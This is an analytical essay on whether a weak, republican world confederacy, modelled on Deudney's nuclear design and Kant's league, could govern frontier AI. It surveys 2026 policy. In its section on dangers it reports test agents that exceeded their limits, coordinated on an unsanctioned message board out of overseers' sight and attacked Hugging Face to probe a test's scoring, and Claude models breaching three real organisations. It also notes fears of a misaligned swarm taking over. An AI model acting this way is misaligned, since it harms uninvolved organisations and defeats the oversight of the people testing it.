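# Governing advanced AI through a weak world confederacy: republican designs and their enforceability

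## What a weak confederacy is and what it would have to govern

A weak world confederacy is a union of states that jointly limits a dangerous technology, has little or no armed force of its own and lets its members leave. The idea descends from eighteenth-century plans for a lasting peace among European states, and it returned after 1945 as a possible answer to nuclear weapons. It appealed because states may want a shared limit on something that could destroy them without wanting a world government to impose it. Since 2023 scientists, company heads and governments have asked for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their proposals include parts of a confederacy, such as an inspectorate or a council that meets once AI systems cross a danger threshold. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the fullest constitutional design,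 but he wrote it for nuclear weapons, so applying it to AI goes beyond that proposal.

### Four questions about any union of states

Writers use "league", "confederacy" and "federation" loosely, so it helps to ask where a union's authority comes from, whether its law binds states or reaches persons (including companies), who controls the armed forces, and whether members may leave.

| | Source of authority | Whom the law binds | Who holds the force | May members leave? |
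|---|---|---|---|---|
| League | A treaty; joint action needs fresh consent each time | States, by promise | The members | Yes |
| Confederacy | A treaty that sets up standing common organs | States | The members, wholly or nearly so | Yes, usually after notice |
| Federation | A constitution | Persons as well as member governments | Mostly the centre | Not freely |
| World state | A constitution for everyone | Persons everywhere | The centre, with a monopoly of the weapons of war | No |

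Whether the common law binds only states or also reaches persons affects how it can be enforced. If it binds only states, a violator is a government with its own courts and army, and the other members can pressure it, exclude it or fight it. If the law reaches persons, a court can fine a company or jail a manager without confronting a whole country. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 15 (1787) that legislating for states instead of individuals was the great flaw of the first American confederation. Private companies do most of the AI work that worries people, so a confederacy that binds only states would depend on each state to bind its own companies.

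Real bodies rarely fit one row of the table. The United Nations (UN) rests on a treaty, the Charter of 1945, and its General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, as in a league. The Security Council's decisions, however, legally bind every UN member, including the great majority with no seat on it. The UN has no army and borrows its peacekeepers. The Charter has no clause on leaving, though Indonesia announced its departure in 1965 and returned the next year.

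The European Union (EU) also rests on treaties, has no army and allows a member to leave after notice, as Britain did in 2020. So far it is a confederacy. Yet EU regulations apply directly to people and companies, and national courts enforce them without waiting for a national statute, which is a federal trait. The United States comes out as a federation on all four questions, though not a pure one. Its framers wrote the Constitution in the name of the people, federal law reaches persons, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state cannot secede on its own. The states still keep their own police and, in normal times, command their National Guard units. The mixtures arise because founders settle each question separately, under whatever pressure they feel at the time. (How well the UN and the EU have enforced their rules is a different matter from their legal form.)

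### "Weak" and "republican"

A confederacy is weak if its common body (the council, inspectorate, court and any joint laboratory) has a narrow remit, perhaps a single technology, and few or no soldiers. That body's decisions can still be legally binding. For example, a council without troops could have the legal right to inspect every large data centre on Earth, though the hard part would be getting its inspectors admitted.

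"Republican" here refers to a political tradition that runs from Roman writers to the American founders, not to the US Republican Party. Writers in this tradition held that a constitution must prevent unchecked power, and they relied on divided authority, law and representation to do so. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), gave the modern version of the tradition's central idea, freedom as non-domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. Among states, the master might be a great power, a company or the common body itself, so a republican design has to restrain all three. Deudney calls an order held together by such mutual restraints a "negarchy".

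### Chips, training and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Each is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with mostly random weights and have the network predict the next token, or fragment of text, across trillions of tokens. After each batch of text, a program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In later stages, developers reward the network for good answers and completed tasks. They then run the finished model for customers or for themselves, increasingly as an "agent" that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a programming terminal.

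Training a frontier model takes an industrial plant. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion weights, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations (FLOP). A leading AI chip of that time sustained roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in such work, so one chip would have needed about 3,000 years, and the 16,000 chips Meta used at the peak would have needed about ten weeks. The model is long out of date, but most frontier developers no longer publish these figures.

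Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. The US government uses this narrow supply to restrict what China can buy, though it licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Frontier models also come from only a handful of laboratories, all in the United States and China, as Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill added that AI can also do harm far from the frontier, wherever people deploy it without safeguards. A confederacy with a narrow remit would leave its members to deal with most of that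 harm.

Training needs buildings, power and chips that inspectors could in principle find, but the finished model is a file. Meta's model, with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and one or two servers can run it. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, whereas each new nuclear bomb needs its own nuclear material. After a theft, or after a developer publishes the weights, nobody can reliably recall the copies. Competitors can also copy part of a model's ability without the file by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

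### The dangers, and two incidents of 2026

People who call for international control of AI cite the risks that humans could lose control of AI systems, that people could misuse them, and that a state or company could get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

Loss of control was mostly a theoretical worry until recently. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Later that month,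 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

People had given the models hacking exercises in both cases, and Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, so neither case shows a system taking up crime unprompted. Both show that a failed test inside one company can become an attack on an organisation that never agreed to take part. Dario Amodei (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons to slow down. The other is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, not a measured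 forecast, and he grants that the damage in July was minimal.

Misuse is when a person or government uses a working AI system for a harmful purpose. Amodei's examples are cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Because model weights are easy to copy, safeguards around a model last only as long as the developer alone has the weights.

People agree least about dominance, because each party fears a different master. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned at a summit in Barbados in November that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. His co-host, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley, complained that small states often have no say over rules that affect them. She wanted AI laboratories to pay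 if their agents hack a bank in Barbados, and she wanted her government to have an off switch for the AI it buys. In republican terms, she was asking for a check on power that others hold, whether or not they intend to abuse it.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. His essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name. A follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible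 and undesirable, and he still wants export controls on chips for China.

That last condition is awkward for any union that would include China, because a pacing plan that promises one side a lasting lead gives the other little reason to sign. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins.

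### The rules in force in December 2026

Most of the leading developers are American, and the main federal instrument that covers them is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and a board committee to follow up on the findings. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December officials and companies added voluntary deadlines of the end of 2026 for an auditor and 31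 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Binding American rules exist at state level. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the two official statements. Both provide for an exchange of views and a line for reporting incidents, but neither limits what anyone may build. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

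When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they went a little further and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks, so neither side appears to have a text to hold the other to. VOA also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

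The UN has built bodies that inform and convene. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel can advise governments but cannot order them to act. Even its advice depends on a balance, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes as fragile, between governments' desire for findings that fit political realities and scientists' need to be free from political influence to be credible.

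On 21 September, 22 leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway had launched. It asked UN members to explore an institution that could go beyond advice by setting standards, enabling verification and convening states when AI crosses capability thresholds. No other government proposal that autumn came as close to a common body, but the call is only a request and includes no thresholds or testing regime. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By November, the signatories had grown to 32 states and the European Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

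Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked states at the Barbados summit to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight. Gill had already explained that the framework would be a structure around which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The Security Council, the one UN organ with broad power to bind states, discussed AI in September. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes many Council members for worrying about intruding on the work of other UN agencies. A larger obstacle is that the United States and China each hold a veto there.

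China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China's proposals stress equal access, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN, but they set no upper limit on anyone's models. Within China, however, companies that offer generative AI to the public must by law meet content and security rules the government issued in 2023.

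The EU has gone furthest in binding companies from outside its own territory. Its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Meta's 2024 model took almost four times that many. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission may demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American or Chinese company can avoid these powers by keeping its model off the European market. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national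 security purposes, so even under the Act no government has accepted a limit on the AI it builds for its own armed forces.

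## The case for mutual restraint without a world state

### Kant's league of free states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant asked how states could end the constant threat of war between them. He chose a league of free states over a world republic, although his own reasoning seemed to lead to the republic. He thought people without a common law ought to accept enforceable laws, and he granted that states in the same position rationally ought to do so too.

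Kant had several reasons for proposing a league of states rather than a world state. He argued that a state already has a legal order at home, so outsiders have no right to force it into a larger one. He also thought that states don't want a world republic, and that a league that holds back war was better than nothing, though he warned that fighting could break out again at any time. And he feared that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so that a single world monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Scholars disagree about whether the league was his ideal or a second best. If it was a second best, more dangerous weapons could be a reason to go beyond a league.

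In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Campbell Craig gives a more modern version of the fear of despotism. Nobody could flee a world tyranny, as people can flee a national one, and there would be no other states to defeat it. Craig takes this seriously, but he replies that no war in Kant's day could have killed everyone, so leaving states free to fight is now much riskier.

Kant's league had fewer institutions than a confederacy. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he described a congress of states that its members could dissolve at any time, and he contrasted it with the American union, which rested on a constitution. The league had no inspectors or common army, so peace depended heavily on what its members were like. Kant wanted each of them to be a republic, because citizens who have to pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate to start one. A union that needs China as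 a member cannot count on all its members being republics in Kant's sense.

### Why Deudney rejects both anarchy and a world state

In the Theory Talks interview *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney argues that people can tolerate anarchy (the absence of a common government) only while they have limited means of hurting one another. He grades this capacity for mutual harm, or "violence interdependence", as absent, weak, strong or intense. He thinks states can get by without a common government when it is weak or strong, though they will fight wars, but not when it is intense.

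On this view, political units have grown larger as weapons have become more powerful. The industrial wars of the twentieth century left European states too small to protect their people, and continental states such as the United States and the Soviet Union became the leading powers. Long-range nuclear missiles then made even them vulnerable, because a missile can reach almost any target within an hour and no country is big enough to absorb a full attack. States usually protect people by gathering weapons and keeping them ready. Deudney thinks this works while weapons are scarce and slow, but that once they are plentiful and fast, each state's readiness leaves other states' leaders less time to decide whether an alarm is real.

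Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, adds a danger that scientists recognised only in the 1980s. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight, chill continental interiors for several years and ruin harvests. An attacker's own people could therefore starve even if the victim never fired back. That gives rivals a shared reason to disarm, whether or not they trust each other.

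None of this proves that anarchy must end in nuclear war. Nuclear-armed rivals have faced each other since 1949 without fighting one, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that fear of retaliation would keep the peace. Deudney replies that the peace has depended largely on luck, above all in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He also concedes, in the Theory Talks interview, that nobody has good grounds for estimating how likely nuclear use is. His first premise is therefore partly a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and a reader who trusts deterrence will not share it.

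Deudney rejects a world government as the remedy for anarchy among states because governments also kill people, sometimes their own, and a tyrannical world state would leave its victims no refuge. He therefore adds a third basic form of political order, negarchy, turning other theorists' line from anarchy to hierarchy into a triangle. In a negarchy, the parties restrain one another and none commands the rest. His main historical model is the early United States. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, explains the idea by contrasting Thomas Hobbes, who accepted absolute rule as the way out of anarchy, with John Locke, who put liberty first. Republicans, as Deudney reads them, avoid that choice by mixing anarchy and hierarchy at different levels of political life.

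A union of the whole world would also have no foreign enemy. Governments often cite foreign threats, real or invented, to justify heavy taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent. Deudney infers too quickly that a world union could do without an ordinary army, and so without the usual means of oppression. A member might rebel, as the southern American states did in 1861, and the union would have to respond somehow. The union would also still face outsiders until every heavily armed state had joined, which could take decades.

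Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that the traditional routes to a world state, conquest and union against an outsider, are closed. Nuclear weapons have made rivals easy to destroy but very hard to conquer, and a planet without outside enemies has nobody to unite against. He expects any exit from anarchy to come through progressively deeper arms control. Inoguchi complained that Deudney's book did not explain how anyone would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons without a good deal of the violence and hierarchy that the theory aims to avoid.

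### The nuclear design, part by part

Deudney proposes a nuclear union with a constitution that bars everyone, including the common body, from holding deployed nuclear weapons. Ideally, the common body would have almost no armed force at all. He wants the union to be confederal, with explicit ways for members to withdraw, though he sets no notice period or conditions. A right to withdraw addresses the fear of a tyranny that members cannot leave, but it also means that the union cannot rely on law alone to keep a member from rearming.

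To reduce their nuclear arsenals, members would first inventory the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, stop producing plutonium and cut back uranium enrichment. Deudney estimates that the world's stock would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium, and instruments can detect its radiation. Members would then dismantle all deployed weapons and shrink the stock, but keep the means to rebuild some weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites with air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every member state, and members would monitor one another's sites.

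A recessed arsenal has no weapons ready to fire, so nobody could start a nuclear war on a few minutes' notice. If one member began to rebuild its weapons, the others would see it and could do the same, so some deterrence would survive. Deudney prefers this arrangement to destroying the remaining nuclear material or giving a global guardian a monopoly on it, because he expects nuclear states to resist both.

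Inventories don't stop anyone from inventing new weapons. Deudney would therefore add test bans and a version of the "open labs" that the physicist Niels Bohr proposed early in the nuclear era. States would publish the results of their weapons tests, or test only in cooperation with all other states. Deudney would eventually extend this openness to weapons design, which he admits is radical by present standards. His model is the Antarctic Treaty, which combines disarmament and open science with short-notice inspections.

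Deudney would use the time that rebuilding takes to bring more people into the decision to use a weapon. An American president can currently order a nuclear launch alone. Under concurrent authority, the order would need the consent of more than one independent party, possibly including an international one. Luis Cabrera, who interviewed Deudney in 2016, describes an option in *Bounding Power* in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release it only under certain conditions.

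Members would write these checks into their own constitutions in parallel. Each country's institutions would then restrain its leaders, so the union would not need a general enforcer. But a constitution restrains leaders only where courts and legislatures can defy them. The same clauses would not restrain American and Chinese leaders equally, and Deudney does not explain how members would compensate for the difference.

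Leaders and officials would also lose part of their sovereign immunity. Anyone who broke the nuclear rules, including a president, could be tried in courts with universal jurisdiction over such cases, and police everywhere would follow common standards. This part of the design is federal because the law applies directly to individuals. It is also hard to reconcile with the right to withdraw, since a government that left the union would probably shield its own officials, and Deudney does not settle whether the courts could still try them.

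He wants schools in every member state to teach what nuclear weapons do, and he wants leaders to meet periodically and swear loyalty to the union's constitution. He also suggests that members might occasionally set off a nuclear weapon in a remote place, with the responsible officials seated at the minimum safe distance. States without nuclear weapons could begin the teaching and ceremonies among themselves, then press the nuclear states to join. The union could start this way, but its first members would have no nuclear weapons to give up.

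### Craig's objection

Craig shares Deudney's fear of nuclear anarchy but thinks only a Weberian world state can end it. He takes the concept from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who says such a state has a monopoly of force that the nations of the world accept as legitimate, can make and enforce law over all of them, and can act as a single agent. Wendt believes a world state will come whether or not anyone plans it, because weaker societies will find no other dependable protection from powerful ones. He does not expect it to be very centralised. It could leave cultures and local politics alone as long as it stopped states from waging war.

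Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* concentrates on the monopoly of force. Even a few nuclear missiles can decide a war, and they are easy to hide, so a state that disarms while a rival cheats could lose everything. In 1946, during the debate that led to the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff held that a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough. Only the United States had the bomb then, but nine states have it now. If each were independently 99 per cent certain to comply, the chance that all nine would comply would be about 91 per cent.

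Craig concludes that states will disarm only if some authority can verify that everyone else has disarmed and force violators to disarm. A world body without a monopoly on the weapons of war could not force a nuclear power to do anything, and would sooner or later have to give way or fight.

He also argues that only the United States has the resources and the liberal tradition to build the kind of loose union Deudney describes, so in practice it would be a Pax Americana. Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin did in 1946, when Western officials would have staffed the inspectorate. The members would then face nuclear-armed outsiders and need an army and a foreign policy after all.

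Craig doubts that the union could stay free of hierarchy even if every state joined. A hidden bomb would be a mortal threat to it. To find one, inspectors would need the power to search anywhere, including military bases and perhaps private homes, and someone would have to overpower any government that resisted. The union would then have many of the powers of the world state that Deudney wanted to avoid. Craig would rather admit this at the start and look for ways to keep a world state from becoming tyrannical.

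Craig's evidence explains why states refuse to disarm better than it supports his remedy. The Cold War superpowers would not disarm without near-certainty, but as Craig himself writes, they also would not place themselves under a world state they could not control. The 1946 precedent therefore counts at least as heavily against his proposal as against Deudney's. Craig relies on great powers coming to see that anarchy threatens them all, but if they did, they might also accept Deudney's less demanding union.

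The charge of American domination rests partly on a 2012 paper in which Deudney and John Ikenberry called for the United States to help spread liberal democracy. Deudney's nuclear design does not depend on that policy, and Craig acknowledges that Deudney's later article leaves the ideology out. It remains unclear who would staff and pay for the inspectorate.

### Deudney's answer, and what Lewis-Jones adds

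Deudney's article "Going Critical" and Craig's article appeared in the same 2019 special issue. The editors, Beardsworth, Behr and Luke (2019), note in *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century* that the two disagree about what should replace the present order. Craig, who had seen Deudney's text before publication, quotes its proposal for an arms control regime so important that even the most capable states come to depend on it for their security. States would then no longer live in anarchy, but none would have a master.

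The most direct answer to Craig comes from Deudney. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) reports his argument that states of every ideology want to survive physically, and that they are far more likely to agree on cuts each can verify than to create a central organ and give it decisive military power. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the cuts would reach zero, and Deudney himself expects governments to keep relying on their own arms.

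The recessed arsenal also gives Deudney a reply to Craig, although he does not present it as one. If rebuilding took three months and monitors noticed the work within two weeks, a cheater would have a head start of at most two weeks and would soon face rivals with weapons of their own. States could accept that risk with much less than 99 per cent assurance. The arrangement works less well against undeclared weapons, because a member that had kept some could attack the others' sites before anyone rebuilt. This is presumably why Deudney wants the sites fortified and defended.

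Lewis-Jones also suggests that deep arms control might be enough if it removed the danger of a severe nuclear winter, which might not require eliminating every warhead. Craig's demand for near-certainty is most convincing when states have agreed to give up all their warheads, because a single hidden bomb would then give its owner a monopoly. If each nuclear power kept a few dozen weapons that could survive an attack, a handful of hidden extras would change little, though nuclear war would remain possible.

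Deudney can also point out that the largest cuts in nuclear arms came as the Cold War ended and in the years that followed, without any world state. He credits ideas like his own with guiding the earlier diplomacy between Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan, which helped make those cuts possible. But most of the treaties of that period dealt with missiles and aircraft and left the warheads largely alone, and several have since lapsed or lost a party. Deudney blames states for failing to persist, though Craig could reply that states remain free to stop as long as no authority stands above them.

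Lewis-Jones thinks both men have seen the danger but that neither explains why governments that know about it don't act. He cites a wargame about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. His explanation is "ontological security", a state's need for a stable picture of itself. Nuclear weapons and a familiar enemy become part of that picture, so governments keep up a dangerous routine. He wants the great powers to move to "common security", in which rivals seek safety together rather than against each other. The theory is hard to test because almost any refusal to disarm would fit it. Craig's simpler explanation, that no state wants to disarm while its rival cheats, covers the same refusals.

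Reformers also cannot count on a disaster to change minds. Deudney used to think that the use of a nuclear weapon might shock states into reform, but by 2016 he feared that it could set off more arms racing and further nuclear use.

### How far the argument carries over to AI

Deudney's chapter on the nuclear design does not mention AI, and he mentions it only in passing in the 2016 interview. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the republican idea of non-domination to AI, but it is about authority held by a superintelligent system and does not discuss Deudney's union of states. Neither author has proposed the analysis below, which examines how well the nuclear argument fits AI.

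| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | None in the warheads, though reactors use similar materials | High; one model can help with medicine, software and cyberattacks |
| Owners | States | Mostly private companies |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips and data centres |
| What is easy to hide | Finished weapons | Copies of the weights, and the purpose of a computation |
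| Source of harm | People who order an attack or mishandle a weapon | People who misuse a system, or the system itself |

AI only partly fits the premise about protection. A software attack can cross any border in seconds, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a test at another company. But they did little damage, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons has been clear since Hiroshima. AI may also help defenders, for instance by finding flaws in software before attackers do. The claim that AI will create intense violence interdependence is still a forecast, and governments that doubt it have little reason to accept Deudney's remedy.

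Loss of control over a powerful AI system is a closer parallel to nuclear winter, because the harm could fall on the developer's own country as well as on its rivals. These countries therefore have a common interest in preventing it. But a government can persuade itself that its own laboratories are careful enough, and then it will see the danger only in other countries' AI.

AI might also reopen the route of conquest. Deudney considers it closed because no state can get far enough ahead of its nuclear-armed rivals. A long lead in AI might change that, for example by helping a state find the submarines that carry its rivals' missiles. In 2016 Deudney already saw signs that better computing and cheap underwater drones were making the oceans transparent. Those signs don't prove that any navy can reliably find submarines. But if rivals believe their submarines could be found, they have more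 reason to want limits on AI, and the leading state has more to lose by accepting them.

Advanced AI strengthens the case against hierarchy. Tyrants have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI systems did that work, nobody would be left to refuse. A world state or a company with a monopoly on frontier AI could be harder to resist than anything Kant imagined.

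Deudney's point about the missing enemy, however, is weaker when applied to AI. An AI system that had escaped its developers would be a hostile force inside the union's territory. Officials could cite it to justify searches, secrecy and emergency powers, and they might have good grounds. Deudney concedes a similar problem with nuclear terrorism, where he expects countermeasures to erode individual rights. A union formed to control AI therefore could not assume that peace among its members would remove the excuse for repression.

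The design would need changes, most of all to the recessed arsenal. Inspectors who measure carefully can detect that plutonium has left a store, but when someone copies a model file, nothing goes missing. A data centre could also load stored weights much faster than engineers could rebuild a warhead, so members would have to hold back computing power more than models.

Open laboratories could do harm, because published weights and training methods give others much of an AI system's capability. The basic physics of the bomb is also widely known, but a lack of fissile material stops most would-be builders. Members could publish safety test results and accident reports while keeping weights and methods secret. Rivals would then have to take more on trust, which Bohr's openness was meant to avoid.

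Concurrent authority works best for rare decisions. Leaders almost never consider using a nuclear weapon, but people use AI models constantly, mostly for harmless work, and no council could approve each use. A council could vote on rarer events, such as a very large training run or the release of a powerful model's weights. Refusing one of these would still forgo more benefit than refusing the use of a nuclear weapon, because the blocked model might have helped develop a drug.

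Private ownership makes part of the design easier, because a legislature can license AI companies without amending the constitution or confronting its own army, and it can make their executives criminally liable. A government would still have to restrain itself in its military and intelligence projects.

Criminal trials, however, deter people but not an AI system that acts without orders. Prosecutors could at most charge its developers with recklessness. The checks in Deudney's design also depend on people understanding one another well enough to notice cheating. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. A council that supervises AI relies on the same assumption, which would be false for a much more capable system.

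Craig's demand for near-certainty is easier to meet for AI in some respects. Inspectors could find the largest data centres with fair confidence, as long as frontier training needs so many chips and so much power, and a state that secretly kept a copy of an old model would not gain a decisive weapon. But inspectors would know far less about what the chips were computing. This is a more serious problem if AI can greatly speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, because a secret lead of a few months might then matter as much as a hidden missile. Rivals could tolerate some cheating and catch up if progress stays gradual.

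Craig's question about who would run the union also has a different answer for AI. The frontier laboratories are in both the United States and China, so neither country could run an inspectorate alone. China could still suspect, as Stalin did in 1946, that the inspectors would mainly protect an American lead, especially while Washington restricts China's access to chips. If either country stayed out, the members would face a rival with frontier AI and no limits on it, and they would soon want the common army that Deudney's design was supposed to make unnecessary.

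## Who joins and how votes are counted

Only the United States and China have frontier laboratories, so a union that limits frontier AI will eventually need both, though not at the start. It could begin as a bargain between the two, a coalition of democracies, an assembly of smaller states or a treaty open to nearly all states. The founding members will write the first voting rules, and later members will have to accept them or negotiate changes.

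| Who starts | Who gains most | Who has no say at first | How it could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | The two AI powers | Every other government | Others accept terms they did not write |
| A coalition of democracies | The United States and its chip-making allies | China, Russia and most developing countries | Outsiders buy in, or accept limits in return for trade |
| An assembly of smaller states | States with little influence now | Both AI powers, unless they choose to come | States join one by one until staying away becomes costly |
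| A near-universal treaty | States exposed to harm that they cannot prevent | Nobody, in principle | It starts large, if enough states sign |

### A bargain between the two AI powers

The United States and China could limit almost all frontier development even if no other country signed an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by these two countries. Members would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people would keep access to current, safe applications.

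Such a bargain needs only a few parties to agree, and it would protect people in countries that never signed. But those countries would depend on two powers that check each other and that nobody else can check. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), the activist Rufo Guerreschi warned that other states would refuse to obey strict bans and oversight unless they took a full part in writing them.

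The two governments have also wanted different things from talks. At their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Endowment advises Washington to reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. If Washington followed that advice, its negotiators would have little to offer that China has asked for.

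The US-China dialogue agreed in 2026 is less ambitious. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that even a warning line would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

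### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for a coalition that would start with democracies, with universal membership as a long-term aspiration. The coalition would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict what adversaries can get. This summary comes from a critic, Jordan Ryan, in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026).

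Ryan objects that a coalition cannot see what happens outside it, and that people who had no part in making its rules have little reason to obey them. Membership also would not protect a country from a biological weapon designed with AI. He adds that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a surge of patients.

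His point about verification is right but proves less than he suggests. A coalition would have no inspectors in China, but neither would a UN body that China had not agreed to admit. A coalition could at least begin by inspecting American laboratories, which would give China an example to judge. His point about legitimacy is harder to answer, especially if the members also use their coalition to keep chips from everyone else.

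Under a more detailed plan, the members would build AI together. The philosopher William MacAskill sets it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he wrote for the research organisation Forethought and which also appeared as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. The union would need no army, but it would be weak only in that sense, because it would have a monopoly on AGI.

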